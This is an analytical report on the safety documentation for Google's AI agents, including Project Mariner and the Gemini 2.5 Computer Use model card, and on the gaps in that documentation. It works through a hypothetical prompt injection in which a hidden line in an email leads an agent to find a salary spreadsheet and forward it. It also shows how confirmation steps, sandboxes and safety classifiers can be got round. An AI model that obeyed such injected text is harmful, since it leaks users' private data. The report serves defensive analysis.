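# Google's safety documentation for its AI agents: Project Mariner, Jules, Computer Use, Antigravity and Gemini

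## What Google's agents do and what its safety documents are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a mailbox. Google has released several since December 2024. Project Mariner and Gemini in Chrome operate websites; Jules, Gemini CLI and Antigravity write and run code; and Deep Research researches a question on the web and then writes a report. All of them run on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions, and without it the model could only produce text.

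Google has also published a good deal about the risks of these products, in model cards, help pages, terms of service, research papers and reports on severe risks. These documents are written for different audiences and purposes, so readers need to know what each kind is for before judging what it leaves out.

### How an agent works

Google's developer guide *Computer Use* describes the process in four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing some text. The program carries out that action in a real browser. It then sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. Coding agents run the same loop on text. The model reads files and error messages, proposes a command, and gets the command's output as its next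 input.

In this loop, the model only proposes actions, and the scaffold, which is ordinary software, carries them out. A large part of an agent's safety therefore depends on which actions the scaffold will execute, whether a person must approve them first, and which files and accounts the agent can access. An outside developer writes the scaffold for Computer Use, while Google writes it for a finished product such as Jules.

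A person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer. An agent's loop removes that person, so an agent that misreads a date can book the wrong flight instead of just giving a wrong answer. Errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes fifty steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. This illustration is pessimistic, since an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake on the next pass. Google advises developers to keep Computer Use away from critical decisions, sensitive data and tasks in which nobody could correct a serious error.

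The loop adds a second risk, from attackers, because everything the agent reads goes into the model, including content from strangers.

### One hostile email

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a post by the security team at Google's AI laboratory, opens with a user asking an agent to summarise the day's mail. Suppose one message is from a stranger and contains, below a polite enquiry, an instruction in white type on a white background to find the salary spreadsheet on the shared drive and forward it to a given address before summarising. The user doesn't see the instruction, but the model does because the scaffold gives it the full text of the message.

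The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one continuous text, with nothing that reliably marks which sentences have authority. If the model treats the hidden line as part of its task, it will propose searching for the spreadsheet and then forwarding it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in a web page, email or file and mistakes them for its user's instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. The result here is data exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of private data to an outside party. A chatbot without tools might write a strange summary of the same email, but it could not fetch the spreadsheet or send it to anyone.

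User confirmation requires the agent to get a person's approval before it takes certain actions. In the example, the scaffold would stop before forwarding the spreadsheet and ask the user whether to send it to an unknown address. A user who only wanted a summary should refuse, and the file would not be sent. By then, however, the agent has already followed the hidden line far enough to find the file. Confirmation also covers only the actions that somebody thought to list. If the attacker had told the agent to open a web address containing the salary figures, a rule about sending email would not have applied, and the figures would still have leaked. Users who have already approved many harmless requests may also not read the next one closely.

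A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. If the shared drive is outside the sandbox, the agent's search for the spreadsheet will find nothing, though the sandbox does not help the model recognise the hidden line. The task itself still requires some access. An agent must be able to open mail to summarise it, so an attacker can get around the sandbox by asking for last week's messages instead of the spreadsheet. Google suggests using a virtual machine, a container or a browser profile with limited permissions, and these sandboxes differ considerably in strength. A virtual machine protects the computer it runs on, but if the browser inside it is logged in to the user's mail account, the agent can still send mail.

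Developers can also train the model to ignore injected text. Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 2.5 and says the training lowered the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. It adds that "no model is completely immune" and recommends combining several layers of defence.

### The products and where they stand

Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as the announcement that Google no longer supports a model and will soon turn it off, and a shutdown as the act of turning it off.

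Google has shut down Project Mariner. According to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026), the project's landing page gives the shutdown date as 4 May 2026, and its technology is moving into the Gemini API (which developers use to call Google's models) and Gemini Agent, a feature of the Gemini app.

Google turned computer use from a standalone model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, into a built-in tool of its main Flash model on 24 June 2026 (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Google's guide still listed the old model as a "legacy preview" in September. But according to a 1 October entry in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's developer documentation, the documentation gives 28 July 2026 as the model's shutdown date. The later entry is probably right and the guide out of date, though the entry is second-hand.

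Google has closed Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, to free users and to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced the change for 18 June 2026 and pointed these users to Antigravity's own terminal tool. Organisations that license Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant for businesses, can still use Gemini CLI, as can holders of paid API keys. Since 4 September 2026, Google Cloud has not sold new Code Assist subscriptions through its console to billing accounts without an active one.

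The evidence that Jules is still active is indirect. Google's *Jules is out of beta!* (2025) dates its full release to 6 August 2025. Amplifying, a site that measures the public output of coding agents, attributes about a million GitHub commits to Jules, and its sample of recent work runs to 11 October 2026. This shows that people use Jules, but it isn't official confirmation of the product's status.

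Google's release notes for the Gemini API have dated entries for the developer versions of Deep Research and Antigravity. The notes do not cover Gemini Agent or Gemini in Chrome, which are consumer features, so the last column of the table is less well supported for these two.

| Product | What it does | First release | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner | Operates websites by looking at screenshots | December 2024, as a research prototype | Shut down on 4 May 2026 |
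| Deep Research | Researches a question over many steps and writes a report | December 2024 in the Gemini app; December 2025 for developers | Two developer versions of April 2026 in preview; the first developer version had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 |
| Jules | Works on a code repository in the background | Announced December 2024; public beta May 2025; full release August 2025 | In use, on the evidence of GitHub activity up to October 2026 |
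| Gemini CLI | Writes and runs code from the terminal | June 2025 | Closed to free, Pro and Ultra users since 18 June 2026; open to enterprise licences and paid API keys |
| Gemini in Chrome | Assistant in the Chrome browser that gained the ability to act on pages | September 2025, in wide US release | Consumer feature; no entry in the API release notes |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Model that proposes clicks and keystrokes to a developer's program | October 2025, in preview | Shut down on 28 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes; newer Gemini models have the tool built in |
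| Antigravity | Platform on which several agents plan, write and test code | November 2025; version 2.0 in May 2026 | Current; a hosted Antigravity agent for developers is in preview |
| Gemini Agent | Carries out multi-step tasks from the Gemini app | November 2025 | Active in May 2026, when Google was moving Mariner's technology into it; no entry in the API release notes |

A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had gained built-in computer use in June, and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A developer who had chosen 3.5 Flash after reading its model card would then be running 3.6 Flash without having changed any code. The hosted Antigravity agent, released in May 2026, had a shutdown date less than five months later.

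### The kinds of document

A model card briefly describes one model's uses, limits, evaluations and safeguards. It is suited to developers deciding whether to build on the model, and to researchers and journalists who want the basics. A technical report covers a model or model family in detail, including training methods and benchmark results, and is written for specialists. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's protocol for assessing and mitigating severe risks from its most capable models. FSF reports are mainly of interest to safety researchers and policymakers. They give the full results of the FSF evaluations, which the model cards summarize.

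OpenAI and Anthropic more often publish a system card, which describes a model or product as deployed and is usually longer, with safety tests and their results. The distinction between model cards and system cards matters more for agents than for chatbots. In the email example, the harm depended on whether the scaffold asked before forwarding and whether the agent could access the shared drive. A card on the model alone can report how often injected text succeeds against it, but not what then happens inside Chrome or Jules. The labels are only a rough guide, because a model card can include tests with tools and a system card can omit the scaffold that customers get.

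Information on a particular product tends to be in more ordinary documents. Help pages normally tell users how to switch a feature on, what it can access and what to watch for. Developer guides do the same for programmers. Terms of service are a contract that forbids certain uses and sets out who is responsible when something goes wrong. A warning in the terms is evidence that the company's lawyers foresaw a problem, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

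A known-issues page is a public list of vulnerabilities that a company already knows about and does not reward researchers for reporting again. It is written for bug hunters, but it is useful to everyone else because the company is admitting to specific weaknesses. Security papers are written for other researchers and describe attacks, defences and experiments in detail. They are the most likely place to find measurements, but the system tested may be a laboratory setup and not the product on sale.

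### Seven questions

Because the documents differ so much, it helps to ask the same questions about every product. A blank answer means that Google has published nothing on the point, though it may still have worked on it.

1. Which product and version does the document cover? A card for a Gemini model may say nothing about the scaffold of the agent that uses it, and after an update it may describe a model that no longer answers requests.

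2. Which risks does it name? Prompt injection and mistaken actions are the obvious ones for an agent. A document can be thorough about harmful text and never mention either.

3. Which safeguards does Google describe? A description establishes what Google says it does. It leaves open whether the safeguard works.

4. What did Google test? The gap between this question and the previous one can be wide. When Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash it said that it had trained the model against prompt injection, and The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* objected that neither published research nor red-team results (the findings of people paid to attack the system) backed the claim. The kind of test matters as well. Google DeepMind found that defences which did well against a fixed set of attacks did much worse against attacks that adapt to the defence, and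 warned that the easier test gives a false sense of security.

5. Which results does Google give in numbers? "Significantly improved" is hard to use. A rate is better, but it needs the number and type of attempts behind it, because attackers can try again. If one malicious email in a hundred succeeds and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

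6. Who outside Google checked? Google chooses its own tests and decides which results to print. An outside evaluator with real access to the product can correct for some of that, provided that the evaluator is free to publish. In its summary of the FSF, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it a lot of room.

7. When did the document appear relative to launch? A card that comes out a month late is no help to the people who used the product in that month. For web pages the question is harder to answer, since Google revises them in place. Tech Dev Notes had logged 168 updates to the Gemini developer documentation by early October 2026. One of them, on 19 August, expanded the guidance on detecting prompt injection in Computer Use, eight weeks after the detection feature had launched.

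## Project Mariner, from test prototype to shutdown

Project Mariner was Google's first agent for operating websites. Google called it a research prototype when announcing it on 11 December 2024, and still did in early 2026, a few months before shutting it down on 4 May. In those seventeen months, access went from a waiting list to a $250-a-month subscription, and the agent moved from the user's own browser to virtual machines in the cloud, but Google's published safety information changed much less.

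### What Google told the first testers

Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* reports that an early version called Jarvis was briefly available in the Chrome Web Store in November 2024. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, officially announced Mariner a few weeks later in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, where Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind wrote the passages on agents. Mariner was then an experimental Chrome extension for "trusted testers", with a waiting list for others.

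The post makes three safety claims. Mariner could type, scroll or click only in the browser's active tab. It asked the user for final confirmation before "certain sensitive actions, like purchasing something". Google was also training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over any that third parties injected.

The active-tab limit is the easiest of the three to rely on because an extension can enforce it whatever the model proposes. BGR welcomed it at the time because it stopped Mariner from browsing in the background without the user's knowledge. But the limit did little to restrict the agent's access. The active tab was in the user's own Chrome, presumably with the user's accounts signed in, so a misled agent could have gone from a hostile page to the user's mail in the same tab.

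The confirmation claim is vaguer. Its only example is purchases, so testers could not tell from the post whether Mariner would also stop before sending an email or deleting a file.

Google wrote that it was "working to ensure" that the model learned the right priority when faced with prompt injection. The next sentence claims that this "prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts". Unfinished training can't support that claim, and Google DeepMind later contradicted it by admitting that no model is completely immune.

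Pichai's post also mentions "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations", work with external experts, and a review by Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Committee. This is evidence that Mariner had some testing, but the post gives no results, such as an attack success rate or a count of missed confirmations, and doesn't name the external experts. It also describes this work for Gemini 2.0 Flash and all the prototypes together, so it is unclear how much of it concerned Mariner.

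Google relied heavily on people watching the agent. In Tom's Guide's *Google reveals Project Mariner*, Google product manager Jaclyn Konzelmann stressed how important it was "to keep a human in the loop". This was fairly realistic because the agent was slow and worked in plain view. The task in Google's demonstration took close to 12 minutes, according to Engadget, and a tester could follow a log of its steps and stop it.

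### What the 83.5% measured

The post contains one performance figure for Mariner, a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager. This benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. If Google ran the full set, Mariner failed about 106 tasks.

The score probably overstates Mariner's ability. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, checked every task in the benchmark by hand and judged about 15% of them too easy to test a web agent properly. One is to find the men's 100 metres world record, which a language model can probably give from memory. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed, so each tester has to choose new ones, and the choice affects how hard the task is. On their stricter version of the benchmark, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator scored 68.6%, against the 87% OpenAI had reported. Some of that drop must come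 from the harder tasks, and Mariner's score would not necessarily have fallen as far.

WebVoyager tests whether an agent can finish ordinary tasks when nobody is trying to hijack it, so even a better measurement of that wouldn't be a safety result. A success rate also counts very different failures the same way. An agent that gives up on a hotel search and one that reserves the wrong hotel both lose one point, though only the second has harmed the user.

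One of the ambiguous tasks that Akkil and colleagues found in the benchmark tells the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, though the intent of such tasks is often only to find one. Two people grading the same run could disagree about whether an agent that stopped before paying had succeeded. This ambiguity makes the benchmark a poor test of caution for Project Mariner, whose main safeguard was stopping before it paid.

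### How the 2024 AI Agent Index recorded Mariner

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is an outside database of public information on 67 agents as of 31 December 2024, with 33 fields for each. Google had announced Mariner less than three weeks earlier but had not deployed it, so it did not strictly meet the index's criteria. The researchers included it at their discretion, as they did a few other announced systems from leading companies.

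The AI Agent Index's entry for Mariner lists "None" for safety evaluations by the developer and in all three fields on outside red-teaming. It lists guardrails and the procedures for monitoring the agent and shutting it down as "Unknown", and documentation as "Unavailable".

Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" wherever they found no public information, so "None" does not mean that Google skipped the tests. They also asked developers for corrections, but only 36% replied. The entry looks too harsh about guardrails, since Google had described the active-tab limit and the confirmation step in its launch post. It also lists a WebVoyager score of 90.5% instead of 83.5%. Google had specified that the lower score came from a "single agent setup", so the higher one may come from a different configuration.

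But the entry, like the launch post, contains no safety evaluation results, because none had been published. That was normal for agents at the time. Only 5 of the 67 systems had public information on internal safety evaluations, and 6 on external ones. However, Casper and colleagues name Google DeepMind among the few large companies that developed most of the systems with formal, published safety testing, so inexperience is a weak explanation for the missing results.

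### Ten tasks at once

In May 2025 Google opened Mariner to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month. Android Authority noted that the plan was the only way for the public to get access. According to Google's help page for this version, *How to use Project Mariner*, subscribers had to be adults in the United States with a personal Google account. They could run up to ten tasks at once, each in a browser on a virtual machine.

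Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*, a podcast episode in which Konzelmann demonstrated the new version, describes the change as one from a "disruptive browser takeover" to an "intelligent background assistant". The disruption had come from the active-tab limit, which was also a safeguard. BGR praised the limit but complained that users couldn't do other work while the agent was running.

After the move, Mariner worked in browsers on other machines and the user could leave while it worked, so the active-tab safeguard no longer described how it carried out tasks. The Chrome extension remained as a way to teach Mariner a task by recording one's screen. The help page and product page for the subscriber version do not repeat the active-tab claim or describe a comparable limit on where the agent could go.

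The virtual machines kept the agent away from the user's own computer and browser. But they could not protect accounts that the user signed in to inside them, and Google was advertising tasks that required signing in. In one example on Google DeepMind's product page, *Project Mariner*, the agent opens an email inbox, finds a recent furniture order and looks on TaskRabbit for someone to assemble it. In another, it searches Google Drive for a family recipe and fills a basket on Instacart. The inbox example resembles the hostile-email case, except that the agent then acts on a different site.

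Supervision also became harder. A user running ten tasks who watches one live view at a time misses nine-tenths of what the agents are doing. Running more tasks also means more failures. At the 83.5% success rate from December 2024, all ten would succeed only about one time in six, assuming the tasks are independent. The later models behind Mariner may well have been better, but Google published no newer figure for the subscriber version on either page.

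When Mariner needed input, it paused and the task appeared under "Needs attention". A user who came back to several of these would have to make decisions about steps they hadn't seen. Google also let subscribers replay a task during or after the run. This improved on the first version in one respect, because users could reconstruct what had happened, but it couldn't reverse a purchase that had already gone through.

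Google was more cautious when it put the same technology into AI Mode in Search. 9to5Google reported that the agent there would compare ticket prices and fill in the forms, and the user would complete the purchase on the seller's site. Mariner's help page, by contrast, suggests "Book me a flight" as a prompt, with the confirmation step as the safeguard on payment.

### What subscribers could read

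In January 2026, the safety passage on the product page was a single sentence, in which Google DeepMind says it recognises its responsibility and aims "to prioritize safety and security in all our efforts". The sentence gives subscribers no information about what Mariner might do wrong or what would stop it.

The help page is much better and describes three safeguards. Mariner asks for confirmation before steps with significant consequences, such as accepting terms of service or completing a payment. It tries to recognise and refuse prohibited tasks. When a site requires a password or payment details, it may pause so that the user can take over the browser and enter them.

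Google also warns that the safeguards "may not always function as anticipated" and that Mariner may fail to ask for confirmation or to recognise a prohibited task. It tells users to supervise closely when a task is important or when they are logged in to sensitive sites, and adds that the safety features are no substitute for their "active oversight". These warnings are more honest than the launch post, which said without qualification that Mariner "asks users for final confirmation". They would be more useful if Google had given some idea of how often the confirmation fails, because a person needs that to decide whether to leave an agent alone with an inbox.

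The larger omission is prompt injection. Google named it as a risk in December 2024, when Mariner had a small group of testers and worked in plain view. The help page's safety section, written for paying customers with ten agents running in the background, does not mention it, though it links to further advice on responsible use. Ordinary users would be less likely to think of prompt injection on their own than of the risks the section lists.

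According to the help page, Google by default used people's conversations with Mariner to train its generative models, but not screen captures or other page content. Users could change either setting. The defaults are sensible up to a point, since a screenshot of someone's inbox is more sensitive than most prompts. But instructions to an agent often contain private details too, such as where and when the user is travelling or what they want to say to a landlord. The page doesn't explain whether Mariner's own written steps counted as conversations or as page content, and a step could easily include something the agent had just read in an email. Google also warned that conversations and browsing data "may be reviewed", and referred users to a separate privacy notice for more about their choices.

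Anyone with the link to a shared Mariner task could see all of its steps, except those the user had taken over and performed. Google told users to check for private information before sharing, but if the task was still running, the link would also show later steps, which the user could not have checked.

### The shutdown

Android Authority, citing Wired, reported that Google had moved staff off the Mariner team by March 2026. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), which reproduces a PCMag story, reports that the May closure came without warning.

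In the notice that replaced the landing page, Google suggests Gemini Agent for complex tasks. According to the help page, users were to delete old tasks, withdraw shared links and change their training settings on the Mariner site. The text of the notice quoted in the press doesn't cover what happened to those tasks, links and settings, or what Google learned from the experiment.

Copies of the product page and the help page survive from January and March 2026. They show what Google was telling subscribers near the end of Project Mariner, but not what it told them in May 2025, because Google revises such pages in place and the help page has no date.

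### Answers to the seven questions

Outside researchers did not fill the gaps. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to identify browsing agents from the traces they leave, covered agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta. It excluded Mariner because the agent was in beta and could not complete the tasks. The table compares the launch post with the product page and the help page.

| Question | Test version, from December 2024 | Subscriber version, May 2025 to May 2026 |
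|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Mariner itself, running on Gemini 2.0 | Mariner itself; neither page identifies the model |
| Risks named | Prompt injection, fraud, phishing | Unintended or harmful actions, private data in shared tasks |
| Safeguards described | Active-tab limit, confirmation, training against injection | Confirmation, refusal of prohibited tasks, user takeover, pause and cancel |
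| What Google tested | WebVoyager; safety evaluations that Google mentions but does not describe | No tests described |
| Results in numbers | 83.5% on WebVoyager; no safety result | None |
| Outside checks | Unnamed external experts, with no published findings | None described |
| Timing | Same day as the announcement | Unclear, since the help page is undated |

The model is a partial exception. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* mentions that versions of that model had been powering Mariner, and the model has its own model card. A subscriber would have had to find that post to know the card was relevant.

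### Whether a prototype needs less documentation

Google's likely defence is that Mariner was an experiment, and for the first five months that's a good defence. A small number of testers had volunteered to try an unfinished tool, and its design was changing so quickly that a detailed safety document might have been out of date within weeks. A small trial is meant to find out what goes wrong, so it would be odd to demand its findings before it starts. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also makes an exception for small trusted-tester releases, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the index's second edition, excludes limited pre-releases.

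Some of this still applied after May 2025. The price and the restriction to American adults probably kept the number of users low. The $250 paid for a bundle of Google services, so it would be unfair to treat it as the price of Mariner alone. Google told subscribers on the product page that Mariner was a prototype, and on the help page that its safeguards were unreliable. Publishing exactly which injections worked could also have helped attackers. Google's competitors were mostly no better. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only 4 of the 30 agents they examined.

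These points do not seem to justify publishing no safety results. The label described how finished the product was, but the danger to users depended on what it could access, which by then included inboxes, Drive folders and shopping accounts. Google had chosen its testers, but subscribers got access by paying. The people whose emails Mariner read had not agreed to this. Concern about helping attackers is a reason to withhold working attacks, but their overall success rate would reveal very little.

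The label also makes the missing numbers matter more. Google told users that the confirmation step might not work and that they should watch for failures themselves. If it had presented Mariner as a finished product, they might reasonably have assumed that the step worked nearly every time. Since Google was relying on users to watch, it should have given them an estimate of how much watching was needed. One page would have been enough for the rate of missed confirmations, the rate of successful injections and a short account of how Google had measured them.

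The defence is also weaker because Google sold access to Mariner for just under a year, and it remained a prototype throughout. Reporters covering the closure, at Digital Trends and Android Authority among others, dated its debut to the I/O conference of May 2025, when subscribers got it, rather than to the trusted-tester release five months earlier. For most people, the paid version was the product. Google sent Mariner's users to Gemini Agent, which has a similar label. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes it as an "experimental feature", for use under the user's supervision.

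## The Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model card

Google released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model to developers and published its model card on 7 October 2025. Versions of the model also powered Project Mariner. The card goes well beyond Mariner's help page by naming prompt injection as a risk and describing several safeguards. But its only figures measure how well the model completes tasks, not how well the safeguards work.

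### What the card covers

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), Google built the model by further training the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to control user interfaces. Google tuned it mainly for web browsers. It also showed promise on phones, but Google had not yet optimised it for desktop operating systems.

The card recommends the model for routine browser work, such as clicking buttons and filling in fields, and for "transactions on behalf of the user", such as organising files and making appointments. Managing files is also on the card's list of actions that need a person's approval. Some of the recommended use is therefore supervised, so the approval step has to work in everyday tasks.

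In its launch post, Google calls this document a "System Card", although the document's title is "Model Card". Like a system card, it covers the monitoring that Google runs around the model and the terms that bind developers, which a card on the model alone could leave out. But it doesn't cover a finished agent, since outside developers build those, and it has no tests of the surrounding safeguards, which a reader would most want from a system card.

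### The capability figures

The card compares Google's model with two Claude models from Anthropic and the OpenAI model behind Operator. The Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager benchmarks consist of tasks on websites, AndroidWorld consists of tasks on a phone, and OSWorld consists of tasks on a desktop computer.

| Benchmark | Source of the figures | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's model |
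|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Official leaderboard | 69.0% | — | — | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager | Official leaderboard, according to the card | 88.9% | — | — | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
| AndroidWorld | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | 56.0% | 62.1% | No access to the model |
| OSWorld | Each company's own report | Not yet supported | 61.4% | 42.2% | 38.1% |

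Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), a document separate from the model card, describes Google's testing methods. For Online-Mind2Web, three people judged each attempt independently and the majority decided, after which the benchmark's organisers validated the result. Google also disabled the model's shortcuts for searching and for jumping to another site, because the benchmark requires an agent to start from a given website and avoid search engines.

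The card attributes the 88.9% WebVoyager score to an official leaderboard, but the methods document describes Google's result as self-reported. Google replaced the benchmark's expired dates and dropped tasks that were still impossible, which left 559 of the 643 tasks. Other companies dropped different tasks and ran the rest at other times, so Google DeepMind warns that such results are hard to compare. Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for AI agents, gave every model the same tasks on the same websites on the same day. Google's model scored nine points lower in that test but had a much clearer lead over OpenAI's. Browserbase's comparison is fairer, though the company isn't entirely disinterested, since it also hosts a public demonstration of Google's model.

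This was a serious effort to measure capability. The human judges were asked to examine the steps each agent took and decide whether it had followed instructions, finished the task and given a correct answer. Google could have measured safety too by having them record whether the agent clicked something it shouldn't have. It reports no such count, although the model failed about a third of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in Browserbase's test.

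### Results "listed below"

The model card's safety section relies on evaluations Google had already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro and describes four further kinds of work. Google ran automated and human evaluations during and after training. Specialist teams attacked the model to find weaknesses. Evaluators from outside the development team carried out "assurance evaluations" to inform release decisions, and Google held ethics and safety reviews before launch.

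The next section, on training and development results, begins with a statement that the results of some internal safety evaluations, with their risks and mitigations, "are listed below". It then describes three risk categories and lists mitigations. The card ends by declaring the model out of scope for an assessment under the Frontier Safety Framework. It does not report how often attacks succeed, how often the model asks for confirmation when it should, or how often the model makes harmful mistakes.

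The most likely explanation is an editing error. Other Gemini cards have almost the same sentence followed by a table of results, and the sentence here also contains a garbled phrase ("based onoff of"). Someone may have adapted the standard text and left out the table, but either way the card doesn't report the results.

Relying on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro is reasonable for some risks. If the older model rarely wrote hateful text, a version trained further to use a computer probably rarely does either, though further training can weaken earlier safety training. Relying on them is much less reasonable for the model's actions, because tests run before the Computer Use tool existed can't show whether the new model presses "Pay" without asking. Google DeepMind's published work on prompt injection against Gemini 2.5 is relevant, but it came out in May 2025, five months before the Computer Use model,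 and Google had since retrained the model to act on screenshots.

For more detail, the card refers readers to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family. But the card describes that report as covering the "generally available" Gemini 2.5 models, and Computer Use was only a preview.

A safety figure would depend heavily on the scaffold each developer builds, as the capability scores do. A developer who lets the agent visit only three trusted sites will have far fewer injections than one who lets it visit any site, so Google could fairly object that a figure would mislead. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that computer-use evaluations are "sensitive to the agent's environment and system instructions", and it dealt with this for the capability scores by publishing the instructions, the settings and a link to its reference software. It could have done the same for an injection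 test.

### Two lists of risks

The launch post lists three risks: intentional misuse by users, unexpected model behaviour, and "prompt injections and scams in the web environment". It says Google trained safety features into the model to address "these three key risks" and refers readers to the card for a description, but the three risks in the card are different.

The card's first category is "intentional adversarial misuse", with prompt injection as the example. The second is mistakes during harmless use, such as clicking the wrong button, filling in the wrong form or taking an irreversible action. The third is the release of sensitive or harmful information, including hateful or illegal content. The post has no direct counterpart to this third category. The post's first category is misuse by the user, which the card does not describe separately.

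The two kinds of misuse need different defences. Asking for confirmation won't stop a user who is deliberately using the agent to break into a website, but a clear question at the right moment may protect a user whose agent has read a malicious page. Putting both in a single category makes it hard to judge whether a safeguard fits the threat, so the post's list is better for developers.

The card also mentions data exfiltration only as a possible result of the model's own mistakes, such as filling in the wrong form. Its passage on prompt injection doesn't mention exfiltration, although the attacker in the hostile-email example was trying only to steal data.

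### A purchase, step by step

Suppose a developer has built a shopping assistant on the model, and a user asks it to buy a particular kettle for no more than £40. The user is logged in to the shop, which has their payment card on file.

The assistant opens the shop's page and sends Google the request with a screenshot. Most of the protection here is up to the developer. Google's developer guide recommends a sandbox, a list of permitted sites and a clean starting state for each task. Google blocks sites it knows have illegal or dangerous content, but this may not help with a new fake shop. The card also has an entry on guardrails to "screen inputs and outputs", but it describes only filters for harmful output. Google gives no figures for how much any of these measures catch.

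After several passes through the loop, the model reaches the checkout and proposes a click on "Place order". Google's training should help here, since it taught the model to recognise purchases, downloads and messages as high-stakes, and to follow a developer's instructions to ask the user first. The developer has to write those instructions, but Google provides a long sample, which tells the model to fill in everything and stop just before the final button. This is convenient for the user, but a dishonest page can record an address as the agent types it, before the button is pressed. Google doesn't report how often the model stops when told to.

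Google's per-step safety service checks the click before the assistant carries it out. Google describes the service as "out-of-model", which is a real advantage because a hidden line that misleads the model may not mislead the service. But if the service is itself a language model reading the same page, one line might fool both. Neither the card nor the post explains what the service can see. A click is only a pair of coordinates, so the service presumably needs the screenshot to know that this one costs £40.

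The service should return a decision that requires confirmation. If it classifies an action as safe, it can return an "allowed" decision or no decision at all. The developer's program therefore can't distinguish a purchase that the service missed from a harmless click, and will carry it out. The miss rate is probably the most useful number Google could publish about the service, but it appears in neither the card nor the post.

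Confirmation again depends on the developer. The service only supplies a flag, and the assistant has to pause, ask the user and wait for the answer. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass this step, but Google publishes nothing on how many comply. It learns of the user's approval through a field that the developer's program fills in, and from that field alone it can't tell whether a person approved the action or the program filled in the approval automatically. The AI Agent Index draws on the card for its 2025 entry on Gemini's safeguards.

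Even an accurate confirmation prompt can fail when the user expects it. If hidden text on the page made the agent choose a different seller or add a warranty, the user would probably still approve, because they asked for a purchase and the prompt is about a purchase. The prompt helps only if it shows the seller, the total and the delivery address. Google's sample code shows the user only the short explanation that comes with the flag.

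Finally, the assistant clicks the button and sends a new screenshot to the model. No software safeguard can reliably undo the order then. The guide advises developers to log every screenshot, proposed action, safety decision and executed action, which would at least let them find out what went wrong. In the launch post, Google urges developers to "thoroughly test their systems before launch", but gives no failure rate to compare their results with.

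### How the developer guide changed

The May 2026 version of the guide still covered the 2.5 model. By late October, computer use had moved into newer models with more control over more kinds of device, and the guide covered those and no longer listed the 2.5 model.

| | May 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
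| What the agent can operate | Browsers; phones with functions that the developer adds | Browsers, phones and desktops |
| Main safety decisions | Allowed, or confirmation required | Allowed, confirmation required, or blocked |
| Built-in policies | No list that developers can configure | Seven categories, some of which developers can disable |
| Detection of prompt injection | No built-in setting | A scan of each screenshot, off unless the developer turns it on |
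| Explanation of the risks | Three risks, with examples | One sentence on untrusted content and errors |

The policies and the detector came with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a copy of the guide from 26 June in Tech Dev Notes (2026) already includes both. The seven categories cover financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, communication, new accounts, changes to files and other data, consent banners, and legal agreements. They improve on the card's loose list of examples because a developer can see what the service is supposed to catch.

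But the new list is narrower in one respect. According to the card, accessing health or financial records requires confirmation, while the corresponding category in the October list protects such records only from unauthorised modification. That category therefore doesn't cover an attacker who reads salary figures without changing them. The sample instructions still cover access to sensitive records, so a developer can restore the protection by using them.

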